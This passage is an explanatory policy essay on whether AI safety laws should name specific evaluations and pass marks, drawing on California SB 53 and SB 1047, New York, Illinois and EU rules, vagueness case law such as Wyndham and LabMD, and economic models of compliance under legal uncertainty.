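# Should the law name the tests AI developers must run? Legal certainty, compliance costs and false precision

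## What would it mean for a law to specify an AI evaluation?

Laws on advanced AI usually require the companies that build the most capable models to find out whether a model could cause serious harm, and to reduce the danger if it could. They mostly let the company decide how to find out. Whether legislators should name the test is as much a legal question as an engineering one, because the wording of a duty determines how much a company can know about its legal position before it acts. Lawyers call this legal certainty. It is different from knowing whether the model is dangerous, and much of the dispute comes from confusing the two.

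### From a test result to a release

An evaluation is a procedure that measures what an AI model can do or tends to do. Suppose a company wants to learn whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The cheapest evaluation is a question set, in which staff ask the model a few hundred questions about laboratory work and count the correct answers. An agent task gives the model tools, such as a web browser or design software, and a job with many steps. Specialists can also test the model's safeguards by trying to talk it into answering requests it should refuse. The most expensive option is a study in which researchers compare how far one group of novices gets with the model and how far another gets with only the internet. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, since knowing facts, carrying out a plan and improving a novice's work are separate abilities.

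The result also depends on how much effort goes into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. A model that answers 58 questions out of 100 on a first attempt might answer 66 with a search tool and several tries at each question. Both figures are correct, so somebody has to decide which test conditions matter.

A developer needs more than a test score to decide whether to release a model. It first needs a threshold, a level of ability above which it treats the model as dangerous. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters on its answers or limits on who may use it, checks whether they work, and then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. California's law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, follows the same order and leaves the release decision to the company.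 The statute, archived in AGORA's collection of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to describe how they set thresholds, how they apply safeguards based on the results, and how they review both "as part of the decision to deploy a frontier model".

### One duty, four wordings

An open-ended duty states a goal or a level of care, such as "reasonable care", and leaves a court or regulator to settle its content when applying it. Legal theorists call this a "standard", an awkward word here because engineers use it for published technical specifications. A named test is an evaluation whose method, and sometimes whose pass mark, a statute or binding rule fixes. These are the ends of a range, and the biological weapons example shows what lies between them. A legislature could write the duty in any of these ways:

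1. A developer shall take reasonable care that its model does not help anyone make a biological weapon.
2. A developer shall test its model for the ability to help make a biological weapon before releasing it.
3. A developer shall test its model for that ability by a method the regulator approves.
4. A developer shall run test T and shall not release a model that scores above S.

Under a "reasonable care" standard, the developer knows the aim but has to guess which tests will meet it. It can look at what competitors do and take legal advice, but nobody can tell it in advance whether a question set will be enough or whether a court will expect a study with people. A judge who hears the case later can weigh what went wrong, what the developer's staff suspected and which better tests existed at the time, including methods invented after the legislature voted. An inspector who visits before anything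 has gone wrong has the hardest job of the three, because there is no list to check against and the inspector needs enough expertise to judge the developer's care independently.

Under a plain duty to test, the developer knows that it must examine this capability and that skipping the work is a breach. It does not know how much testing is enough, and ten easy questions would arguably satisfy the wording. A judge could easily decide a case in which no test took place, but if the test was weak, the parties would still have to argue about what was reasonable. An inspector can confirm that a record of testing exists. None of them can tell from the wording what should follow a bad result, because a duty to test does not require the developer to hold back a model that does badly.

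When the law requires approved methods, an agency decides what the duty involves, and does so earlier than a court would. Once the regulator has published its list, the developer knows which procedure to follow. Until then, or if the list doesn't cover its kind of model, it has to ask and wait. A judge mainly has to decide whether the developer followed the approved procedure, though a company may also challenge the regulator's authority to issue the list. An inspector can compare the developer's records with the protocol. The agency can replace an outdated method without a new vote in the legislature. It can also approve a method but let the developer set the threshold for release.

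Under the test-and-score version, a developer can work out for itself whether release is lawful by running T and reading the score. A judge can compare that score with S, and an inspector can run T again. But this works only if the statute fixes much more than T and S. Suppose S is 60. The model described above is lawful at 58 and unlawful at 66, so the statute would have to specify the number of attempts, the tools, any further training, whether the evaluator switches the safeguards off, which edition of T counts, and who runs it. Each omitted detail leaves some room for the argument about reasonableness that the wording was supposed to end. If the statute specifies every detail, the developer, the judge and the inspector can all tell whether the model passed, but the score indicates whether the model would help someone make a weapon only as well as T measures that risk.

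### The duties legislatures have enacted

The most relevant laws with testing duties are those of California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. None of them specifies a T or an S.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). The biological weapons example falls within the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The listed kinds of incident include a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

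Under the core duty in Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large frontier developer (a revenue limit excludes smaller firms) must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, a document setting out how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, none of which includes the word "test". The closest to testing is "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the developer picks those thresholds.

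The July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 was more specific about testing than the final law. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), it would have required developers to describe in detail their "testing procedures" and the degree to which outsiders could reproduce their assessments. The committee noted that even this draft "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans". *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists testing disclosure among the requirements removed before the bill became law.

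SB 53 does not quite match any of the four wordings above. It makes developers keep their own promises. If a company writes in its framework that it will run T and hold back any model scoring above S, then releasing such a model breaks the law, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For that company, SB 53 works much like a law that names the test. But the company chose T and may change it, provided it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. A company that makes only a few general promises has little to comply with. The level of detail in these frameworks therefore matters a lot, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, lists it among the design choices California makes at the start of implementation.

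When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, she objected in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the amendments answered her concerns by aligning the Act with California's. The amendments take effect on 1 January 2027 and, as in California, still let developers choose their own tests. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the Act gives rulemaking authority to a new state office. Depending on how far that authority reaches, New York might be able to move towards approved methods without another statute.

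Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its duties on frameworks and audits begin only on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's ten matters almost word for word, including thresholds that the developer sets itself. It adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes this as a safety audit of frontier models, which overstates its scope. Under the bill, the auditor examines compliance with the framework section of the Act and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied". NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) is more exact in saying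 that the audits confirm that companies comply with their own standards. If a framework commits the developer to a weak test and the developer runs it faithfully, an auditor could report full compliance.

The European Union comes closest to requiring tests outright. Article 55 of its AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025 to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. Providers must evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, meaning attempts to make the model misbehave. This is stronger than California's wording, because a provider that ran no evaluation would clearly be in breach. But the article does not name the protocols or set a required score, and the duty will change as the state of the art does. A voluntary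 code of practice supplies some of the detail.

At least in the American states, legislators left the test open deliberately. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, argues that legislators should begin with mandatory transparency because AI would soon make any "prescriptive rules" they wrote outdated. Ziosi and colleagues make the related argument that companies hold much of the technical expertise, and that a government that acts too early may entrench policies that do not work. Both are good arguments against writing T into a statute today, but they are weaker against a list of approved methods that an agency can revise every few months.

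Under recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November 2026, the state would set baseline requirements instead of leaving them to companies, and would require independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment (Newsroom America, *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards*, 2026). These are only proposals, and a legislature could draft the baselines in any of the four ways.

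### Four claims and an objection

People who want named tests make four separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Naming the test in the law tells firms what they must do. Unclear wording already appears to be causing trouble in another part of Article 55, the duty to report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and suggests that legal uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be part of the reason.

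Whether naming tests in the law would reduce lawsuits depends on the kind of lawsuit. The Illinois bill lets only the attorney general sue for violations, and a named test would narrow those disputes. But the bill also states that its duties leave all other legal duties and remedies untouched. Unless the legislature changed that clause too, an injured person could still sue under ordinary negligence law and argue that a careful company would have done more.

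Naming a test could also lower costs, especially for small firms, which could follow a published procedure without paying lawyers to guess how a court would rule. They would save money only if the procedure itself were cheap, and a study with human participants would cost a small developer far more than a question set. The remaining claim is that a named test makes the law easier to enforce, because an inspector with no training in biology can check a score but cannot easily judge whether a company took reasonable care.

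The main objection, false precision, is compatible with all of these. A result is falsely precise when an exact figure suggests more knowledge of the risk than the measurement supports. Part of the problem is statistical. If T has 100 questions and a model answers 58 correctly, the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 100), or about 5 percentage points, treating the questions as a random sample of all those the evaluator could have asked. The model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 68%. A limit of 60% would put models scoring 58% and 62% on opposite sides of the law with complete legal certainty, even though the evidence barely distinguishes them.

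A longer test would shrink that error, but T might still measure the wrong thing. SB 53 excludes from catastrophic risk any information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A question set drawn from textbooks might therefore give a high score to a model that adds nothing to what a library offers, and a low score to one that is poor at recalling facts but good at guiding a novice through a failed experiment. The second model would be more dangerous, even though its developer would have known what the law required, complied at low cost and satisfied the inspector.

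## Are open-ended testing duties too vague to follow?

Industry groups made the vagueness complaint most forcefully in 2024, against California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), the failed predecessor of SB 53. The bill would have required developers to test the largest AI models for catastrophic dangers and withhold any that posed an unreasonable risk. Both houses had passed it by the end of August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, according to the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). His main objection was that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how they were used. The veto therefore did not settle whether companies could have told from the bill what they had to do.

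### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Legislators repeatedly reworded the standard for how sure a developer had to be that its model would not cause such harm.

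An early draft of California's SB 1047 offered a "limited duty exemption" to a developer that could, before training a model, "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability. The California Legislature later changed the "reasonably exclude" wording to "provide reasonable assurance". In June a committee proposed dropping the exemption and making reasonable assurance a duty for every developer of a covered model. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), each developer would have had to write a safety protocol before training began. The protocol would have had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a dangerous model, and to identify "specific tests that would be sufficient" for that assurance.

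*SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a campaign page by the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, collected objections to the bill. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, complained of a "chillingly vague enforcement regime". Jon Askonas, a senior fellow there, argued that developers who publish their models for anyone to retrain would be at the mercy of regulators' judgments about which harms were unreasonable. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions, called the requirements technically infeasible. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet also opposed the bill.

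Chamber of Progress complained most about timing. It wrote that developers would be "certifying safety before they have even begun testing the model". They would do so under penalty of perjury, which carries up to four years in prison in California. A company tests a model to find out what it can do, so it would be guessing if it certified the model's safety beforehand.

This overstated what the quoted draft required. Developers did not have to claim the exemption, and a company unwilling to vouch for an untrained model could have accepted the full duties instead. But the June wording created much the same difficulty for everyone. A company about to train a model larger than any before it would have had to list in advance which tests would be enough to show that the model could not help someone make a biological weapon, although nobody knew which tests those were. It would also have had to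 judge what chance of mass deaths counts as unreasonable, which no court had ever decided for an AI model.

Judges decide thousands of negligence cases about hazards such as icy steps and faulty brakes, and people learn from those rulings what reasonable care involves. Catastrophes caused by AI models should be rare, so courts might never hear the cases that would settle what "reasonable" means. I think this was the best argument the bill's critics had, and it applies equally to the final wording.

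### What the final text changed

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". A developer's assurance about a model can prove wrong simply because the model turns out to be dangerous, whereas care is judged by how the developer acted, given what it knew or should have known at the time.

The new wording also dealt with most of the timing problem. Before training, the protocol had to identify a testing procedure that "takes reasonable care to evaluate" whether the model posed an unreasonable risk. The developer had to assess the model itself only before using or releasing it. It also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The new wording replaced the perjury clause with a yearly statement of compliance, signed by a senior officer, which had to include an assessment of the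 risk that following the protocol would not be enough.

Supporters answered the remaining complaint by saying that reasonable care is among the most common duties in American law. Drivers, surgeons and manufacturers owe it, and AI developers already owed it under ordinary negligence law. To help courts apply the standard, SB 1047 listed four considerations as "relevant but not conclusive": the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The Assembly committee had also said in June that the required risk assessments broadly matched what these companies already claimed to do.

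That answers the objection that nobody could understand the duty, but it does not tell a developer when it has done enough. A developer that ran the same tests as its competitors could still be found at fault. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court found tug owners at fault for losing barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings, although few tugs carried radios at the time. The bill required a state agency to issue yearly guidance on more specific components of the duties, but the first edition was not due until 1 January 2027, a year after audits and penalties were to begin. The blogger thezvi points out in *Guide to SB 1047* that the guidance was not mandatory.

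The other reply was that a developer would rarely pay a penalty for guessing wrong. The main civil penalties applied only when a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $100 million, the penalties would be up to $10 million and $30 million. A developer that chose a weak test and released a harmless model would have owed nothing under this clause. The attorney general could still have sued it, because the final text allowed injunctions (court orders to do something or stop doing it) without mentioning harm.

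Linking penalties to harm protects developers from pedantic enforcement, but it also means courts will clarify the duty more slowly. If the attorney general sues mostly after disasters, judges will rarely get to explain which tests a careful developer runs.

### When vagueness makes a law void

A law can leave a good deal uncertain and still be constitutional. Under the due process clauses of the US Constitution, courts strike down a law as "void for vagueness" if it denies people fair notice, meaning that an ordinary person could not tell what it requires or forbids, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it arbitrarily. In *Coates v. Cincinnati* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a pavement and annoy passers-by. People are annoyed by different things, so nobody could know in advance what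 was illegal, and the police could arrest anyone they disliked.

Courts tolerate more vagueness in civil and economic rules. The Supreme Court explained why in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), when it upheld a town's licensing rule for shops selling items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. Businesses can read the relevant law before they act and can often ask the authorities what it means, and civil penalties are less severe than criminal ones. Even in criminal cases, the Court had accepted since *Nash v. United States* (1913) that a defendant's fate may depend on whether a jury later agrees with their judgment on a matter of degree.

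A duty to test frontier models calls for a fairly lenient vagueness test, because the companies have lawyers, plan training runs long in advance, and face civil penalties. The main complication is that *Hoffman Estates* calls for a stricter test when a law threatens protected expression. Chamber of Progress argued that SB 1047 restrained the creation of code and that code is speech. A court that accepted this argument might be less willing to find "reasonable care" clear enough than it would be in a case about brakes.

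### Two data-security cases

No US court appears to have decided whether an open-ended duty to test an AI model is too vague. The closest guide is data security, where the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has long sued companies for poor security under a statute that bans "unfair" practices but does not mention passwords or firewalls.

Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they took payment card data from more than 619,000 customers and caused over $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. When the FTC sued, Wyndham argued that the agency had never told companies which security measures the law required. In 2015 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that argument in *FTC v. Wyndham*. Because the statute was civil and regulated business, the court asked only whether Wyndham could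 reasonably have foreseen that a judge might find its conduct unfair. Congress had defined an unfair practice as one that causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by other benefits. The court concluded that a company can apply that test by weighing the cost of better security against the likely harm.

The facts made this an easy case. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had no firewalls at critical points, left some customer files unencrypted and let some users keep factory-set passwords. The judges thought Wyndham could hardly claim surprise after the second break-in. The FTC had also published a security guide for businesses in 2007 and made its earlier complaints and settlements public. The court accepted that some cases would be borderline, but held that a company has no right to a rule precise enough to remove them all.

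By analogy, a developer that released a powerful model without any test for biological risk would probably lose a fair-notice argument. A developer that ran a question set and had specialists attack the safeguards, but skipped the study with human participants, would have a stronger argument that it acted reasonably, though it would still struggle to show that the law was void.

The weighing test is also harder to apply to AI. Suppose the study would cost $2 million and the harm would cost $1 billion. On a simple comparison, the study is worth running if it reduces the chance of that harm by more than 0.2 percentage points. A hotel company can estimate its risk from how often hackers break into hotels, but an AI developer has no comparable record and would be running the study partly to learn how large the danger is. *Wyndham* doesn't remove that difficulty, and the courts in that case never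 ruled on how much security is enough, because the appeal came before any trial and the company settled later that year.

*LabMD v. FTC* had the opposite outcome, for a different reason. An employee of LabMD, a small medical testing laboratory, had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with the personal details of about 9,300 patients. The FTC found the company's security unfair and ordered it to set up a comprehensive security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, set the order aside as unenforceable.

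The judges imagined what would happen if the FTC later accused LabMD of disobeying the order. The FTC's expert would testify that a reasonable programme includes a particular measure, and LabMD's expert would disagree. The order did not mention the measure, so the judge could not find a violation without adding a requirement after the event. Before a court can punish a company for disobeying an order, it must be able to tell from the order what the company was supposed to do.

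The court in *LabMD* assumed for the sake of argument that the company's negligence was an unfair practice and objected to the wording of the remedy, so the case does not show that a legislature cannot require reasonable care. If other courts follow it in AI cases, an attorney general who proves that a developer's testing was inadequate could not ask for an order to "test reasonably", but would need one that specifies what the developer must run, under what conditions and by when. The judge would in effect be naming a test, but for one company, based on evidence about its model, and with the power to amend the order later. The FTC responded to the decision by writing more detailed security orders, so an enforcer can evidently be this specific when it has to.

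### The undefined words in SB 53

SB 53 is less open to a vagueness challenge than SB 1047 would have been, because it contains no general duty of care. Much of what a large developer must do comes from its own published framework, so it would struggle to argue that it lacked notice of those requirements.

Some of the law's other wording is still vague. The definition of catastrophic risk gives exact figures for casualties and damage, but the Act does not specify how likely the harm must be before the risk counts as "material". Those figures don't help a developer decide whether a one-in-10,000 chance needs attention. Frameworks must also describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", which assumes that such a consensus exists.

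Large developers must send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months or within some "other reasonable timeframe", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The ambiguity is small, and a company can resolve most of it by reporting every three months.

The ban on "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk is more troublesome for testing. A developer might report that its model scored 58% on a biology test and poses little danger, only for outside researchers to get 66% from the same model with better elicitation. The published score was accurate, but a reader could have taken it for the model's full ability. Late changes to the bill reduced this risk by exempting statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, as the California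 Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded in September 2025. A developer that honestly tried to draw out the model's ability should therefore be safe, but one whose staff knew the test was weak might not be. I think that is the right place to draw the line, though nobody can locate it exactly in advance.

The same round of changes narrowed some categories of reportable safety incident to incidents that result in harm. Developers will find it easier to tell when they must report, but the state will hear about fewer near misses.

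SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's rule that each protocol state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. That rule would have helped enforcers. If a framework promises only "appropriate evaluations", a court asked to enforce it would face the same problem as the judges in *LabMD*, although this time the company would have chosen the vague words.

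### The lawsuits of 2025 and 2026

Elon Musk's company xAI has brought two vagueness claims against state AI laws. One challenges California's AB 2013, which since 1 January 2026 has required developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the statute does not specify how detailed the summary must be. xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and published a limited summary the next day, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). On 4 March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement against xAI while the case continues.

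The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the judge's reasons for thinking xAI's vagueness claim unlikely to succeed. The phrase "high-level summary" was perhaps "not the picture of clarity standing alone", but a precise list of twelve topics followed it. xAI objected that the law did not define "dataset", yet used the word with ease throughout its own complaint. It also objected that the list was not exhaustive, and the judge answered that a law with no list at all can be clear enough. He declined to rule on whether the law covers systems licensed from other companies, because xAI had challenged the law only as it applied to xAI and had not alleged that it had any such systems.

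Legislators who write testing duties can learn from this ruling that a general phrase followed by a list of topics is much easier to defend than the phrase alone. SB 53's ten matters have the same structure. But the ruling is preliminary, and Judge Bernal wrote that later evidence might require a different result. On 18 November 2026 xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reverse him. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no published decision as of 28 November.

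xAI's other suit attacks "reasonable care" directly. Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from foreseeable discrimination. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), xAI argued in April 2026 that the law failed to define this and other essential terms adequately, and so left the state's attorney general with almost unlimited discretion. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side but did not adopt the vagueness claim. It relied entirely on equal protection.

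The court may never answer the question. On 27 April a magistrate judge paused enforcement until 14 days after a ruling on an injunction request that xAI had yet to file (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026). On 14 May Colorado repealed the law and replaced it with a version due to take effect on 1 January 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The pause also covers the new law. The pause was still in force in early October, with a hearing on the state's proposed rules due on the 26th (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, suggests in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the new law may make some or all of xAI's claims moot.

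Vagueness claims against technology laws sometimes succeed. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code regulates online services that children are likely to use. On 12 March 2026 the Ninth Circuit agreed that the Code's limits on using children's data and its ban on manipulative designs ("dark patterns") are probably too vague, according to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026). EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* identifies "best interest of children" as part of the problem, and argues that the legislature could remove the vague wording and keep the substance. A family court can apply that phrase to one child whose circumstances it knows, but a website with millions of young users of different ages has no obvious way to do so. "Reasonable care" is easier to defend because it concerns how the company behaved and has a long history in the courts,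 but the ruling shows that a familiar legal phrase can become too vague when a legislature uses it in a new setting.

### Unconstitutional vagueness and expensive uncertainty

On this evidence, a court would probably uphold a duty to take reasonable care in testing frontier models, at least if the statute named the harms and listed some relevant considerations. It would be more likely to strike down a duty to ensure that a model serves "the best interests of society", because neither the company nor the attorney general could identify even a clear breach.

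A law that passes this constitutional test can still be expensive to follow. The developer in the earlier example, which has run a question set and had specialists attack its safeguards, still has to decide whether to pay for the human study. After *Wyndham*, it knows that a judge could rule against it and that it could not object that the case was borderline. It may pay for legal advice, run a study that its scientists consider unnecessary, or delay the release. These costs do not make a law unconstitutional, and a company cannot recover them by showing that the law could have been clearer.

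Winning in court may not help much either. The FTC filed its complaint against LabMD in 2013, and the laboratory stopped operating in early 2014. The ruling in its favour came more than four years later.

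## How does uncertainty about the law change what developers spend on testing?

Economists who have modelled how firms respond to unclear legal duties find that uncertainty can make a firm spend too much or too little, depending on how wide the uncertainty is and how large the penalty is. Critics of open-ended duties usually assume that a developer unsure how much testing the law requires will spend too much. The economists also explain when it is worth removing the uncertainty in advance.

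### When it pays to settle the law in advance

However a legislature words a testing duty, someone has to work out what a careful developer should do. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow focuses on when that work happens. With a precise rule, the legislature or agency does it once, before anyone acts. With an open-ended duty, a court does it afterwards, and in the meantime every firm pays advisers to predict the answer. A rule therefore costs more to write but less each time someone has to follow or apply it. Kaplow treats the law's level of detail as a separate question, since a rule settled in advance can be simple or complicated.

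Precise rules save money when the same question comes up often. Suppose a good test costs R to develop and write into law, while an open-ended duty adds d to the cost of each decision through advice and argument about what it requires. If firms make N such decisions before the test goes out of date, the rule is cheaper when N × d is greater than R.

Suppose R, the cost of naming a test in law, is $10 million. If 5,000 employers that use software to rank job applicants each spend an extra $5,000 a year working out what a vague duty requires, the uncertainty costs $25 million a year, and a named test would pay for itself in about five months. If five frontier developers each release four models a year and spend an extra $100,000 on advice per release, the uncertainty costs $2 million a year. A named test would then take five years to pay for itself, and it could be obsolete long before that.

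These figures are invented, and changing them can change the result for frontier developers. If doubt costs $1 million per release, perhaps because it delays a valuable product, the test pays for itself in six months. The small number of developers is therefore a weaker argument against named tests than it seems. The better argument is that what needs testing keeps changing. Thousands of employers use similar software for the same purpose, but a new frontier model may have abilities its predecessor lacked, so a test chosen for one model may not suit the next.

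### Three rules for retiring pilots

A cheap rule can still be a bad one. *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) separates three qualities that people tend to combine when they call a rule precise. A rule is transparent if its words have a clear meaning that everyone shares, accessible if people can apply it without too much effort, and congruent if it produces the behaviour the policymaker wanted.

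His example is a regulator that wants airline pilots to retire once the risk of keeping them outweighs the cost of replacing them. It could ban pilots from flying after their sixtieth birthday. That rule is easy to understand, but it would ground some safe pilots and might keep some dangerous ones in the air. It could instead ban any pilot who poses an "unreasonable risk of an accident". That sounds closer to the aim, but people would interpret it differently. Or it could publish tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements, which might sort pilots accurately but would be laborious to use.

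Lawmakers face the same choice with AI models. They could set a limit of 60 on test T, like the birthday rule, or ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk, like the second version. A rule like the tables would combine scores on several tests with the tools the model can use, the strength of its safeguards and the kinds of customers who have access.

Diver doubted that a compromise could avoid these trade-offs. If the regulator lets unusually fit sixty-year-old pilots keep flying, it has to define "fit". A developer whose model scored 66 would likewise ask for an exemption because only vetted biologists could use it, and deciding such requests could take as much work as applying the vague rule. Listing relevant factors adds little clarity if the law does not specify what they mean or how much each one counts, and the four considerations in SB 1047 had that weakness.

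He also suggested a way to measure the three qualities, though he thought it expensive and imperfect. Researchers would give a sample of people the rule and some invented cases. Agreement among their answers would measure transparency, agreement with the answers the rule's author wanted would measure congruence, and the time they took to answer would measure accessibility. Someone could try this on SB 53 by asking twenty compliance lawyers whether each of the same ten invented frameworks satisfied the Act.

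His analysis supports both sides of the argument about frontier models. He expected clear rules to work best where a breach is easy to hide, and a half-hearted evaluation is easy to hide because outsiders see the score but not how hard the staff tried. But he favoured flexible rules where mistakes in classification do a lot of harm, and expected vaguer wording where officials have to predict a complicated outcome, such as the effect of licensing a new competitor. Both conditions also apply to releasing a frontier model. He added that large bodies whose members disagree tend to choose vague wording because it leaves them less to agree on, which may explain the enacted laws at least as well as any theory about which tests will last.

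### A firm that has to guess

*Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) models how a profit-maximising firm responds when it does not know what a court will demand. In the model, uncertainty has two opposing effects. A firm that takes too little care may escape liability, which weakens its reason to comply. But each extra bit of care also raises the chance that the firm will pay nothing, which gives it a reason to do more than the law probably requires.

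Their firm chooses how much of a harmful activity to carry on. The same reasoning works for a firm that chooses how much to spend on testing. Call that spending x. A court or regulator will later decide how much was required, and F(x) is the chance that the required amount turns out to be x or less. The firm therefore falls short with probability 1 − F(x), and if it does, it pays a fixed penalty L. It chooses x to minimise

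x + L(1 − F(x)).

If the firm tests at all, it keeps spending until the last dollar of testing reduces the expected penalty by one dollar. This happens when L × f(x) = 1, where f(x) is the density of F at x, or the height of the probability curve there. The firm then has to check that testing at this level costs less overall than spending nothing and risking the penalty.

Suppose L is $20 million and the firm's best guess is that the law requires $10 million of testing. If the firm is certain of this, it spends exactly $10 million, because it would incur the penalty if it spent less and any extra spending would be wasted.

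Now suppose the firm is unsure, and its beliefs follow a bell curve centred on $10 million with a standard deviation of $2 million. In millions of dollars, the height of the curve at a distance d from the centre is 0.1995 × e^(−d²/8). The firm looks for the point where this equals 1/20, or 0.05, so e^(−d²/8) = 0.251, d² is about 11.1 and d is about 3.3. The firm spends $13.3 million, a third more than the law probably requires. If it spent only $10 million, it would have a 50% chance of a $20 million penalty and an expected total cost of $20 million. The extra $3.3 million cuts that chance to about 5% and the expected total cost to $14.3 million.

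With a standard deviation of $8 million, the curve peaks at only 0.0499. Even at that peak, an extra dollar of testing reduces the expected penalty by only $0.998 (20 × 0.0499). Testing always costs more than it saves, so the firm doesn't do any.

| Standard deviation | Cheapest testing budget | Chance of the penalty | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10.0M | 0% | $10.0M |
| $2M | $13.3M | 5% | $14.3M |
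| $4M | $14.7M | 12% | $17.1M |
| $6M | $14.5M | 23% | $19.0M |
| $8M | $0 | 89% | $17.9M |

The budget stays well above $10 million until the standard deviation reaches about $6 million, then drops abruptly to zero. The last row shows 89% rather than 100% because a bell curve this wide gives the firm an 11% chance of satisfying the law with no testing. Without that chance, the firm would still choose not to test, because doing nothing would cost $20 million and the best positive budget would cost about $20.9 million in total.

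The table also helps explain why large companies ask for clear rules even when those rules are strict. A firm in the second row would be better off with a fixed requirement of $14 million than with an uncertain one centred on $10 million. In *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov argue that large, well-advised corporations will accept less favourable rules in return for clarity. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017) adds that more uncertainty about the law or the facts hurts firms when enforcers are more likely to pursue the worst offenders.

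### What the model leaves out

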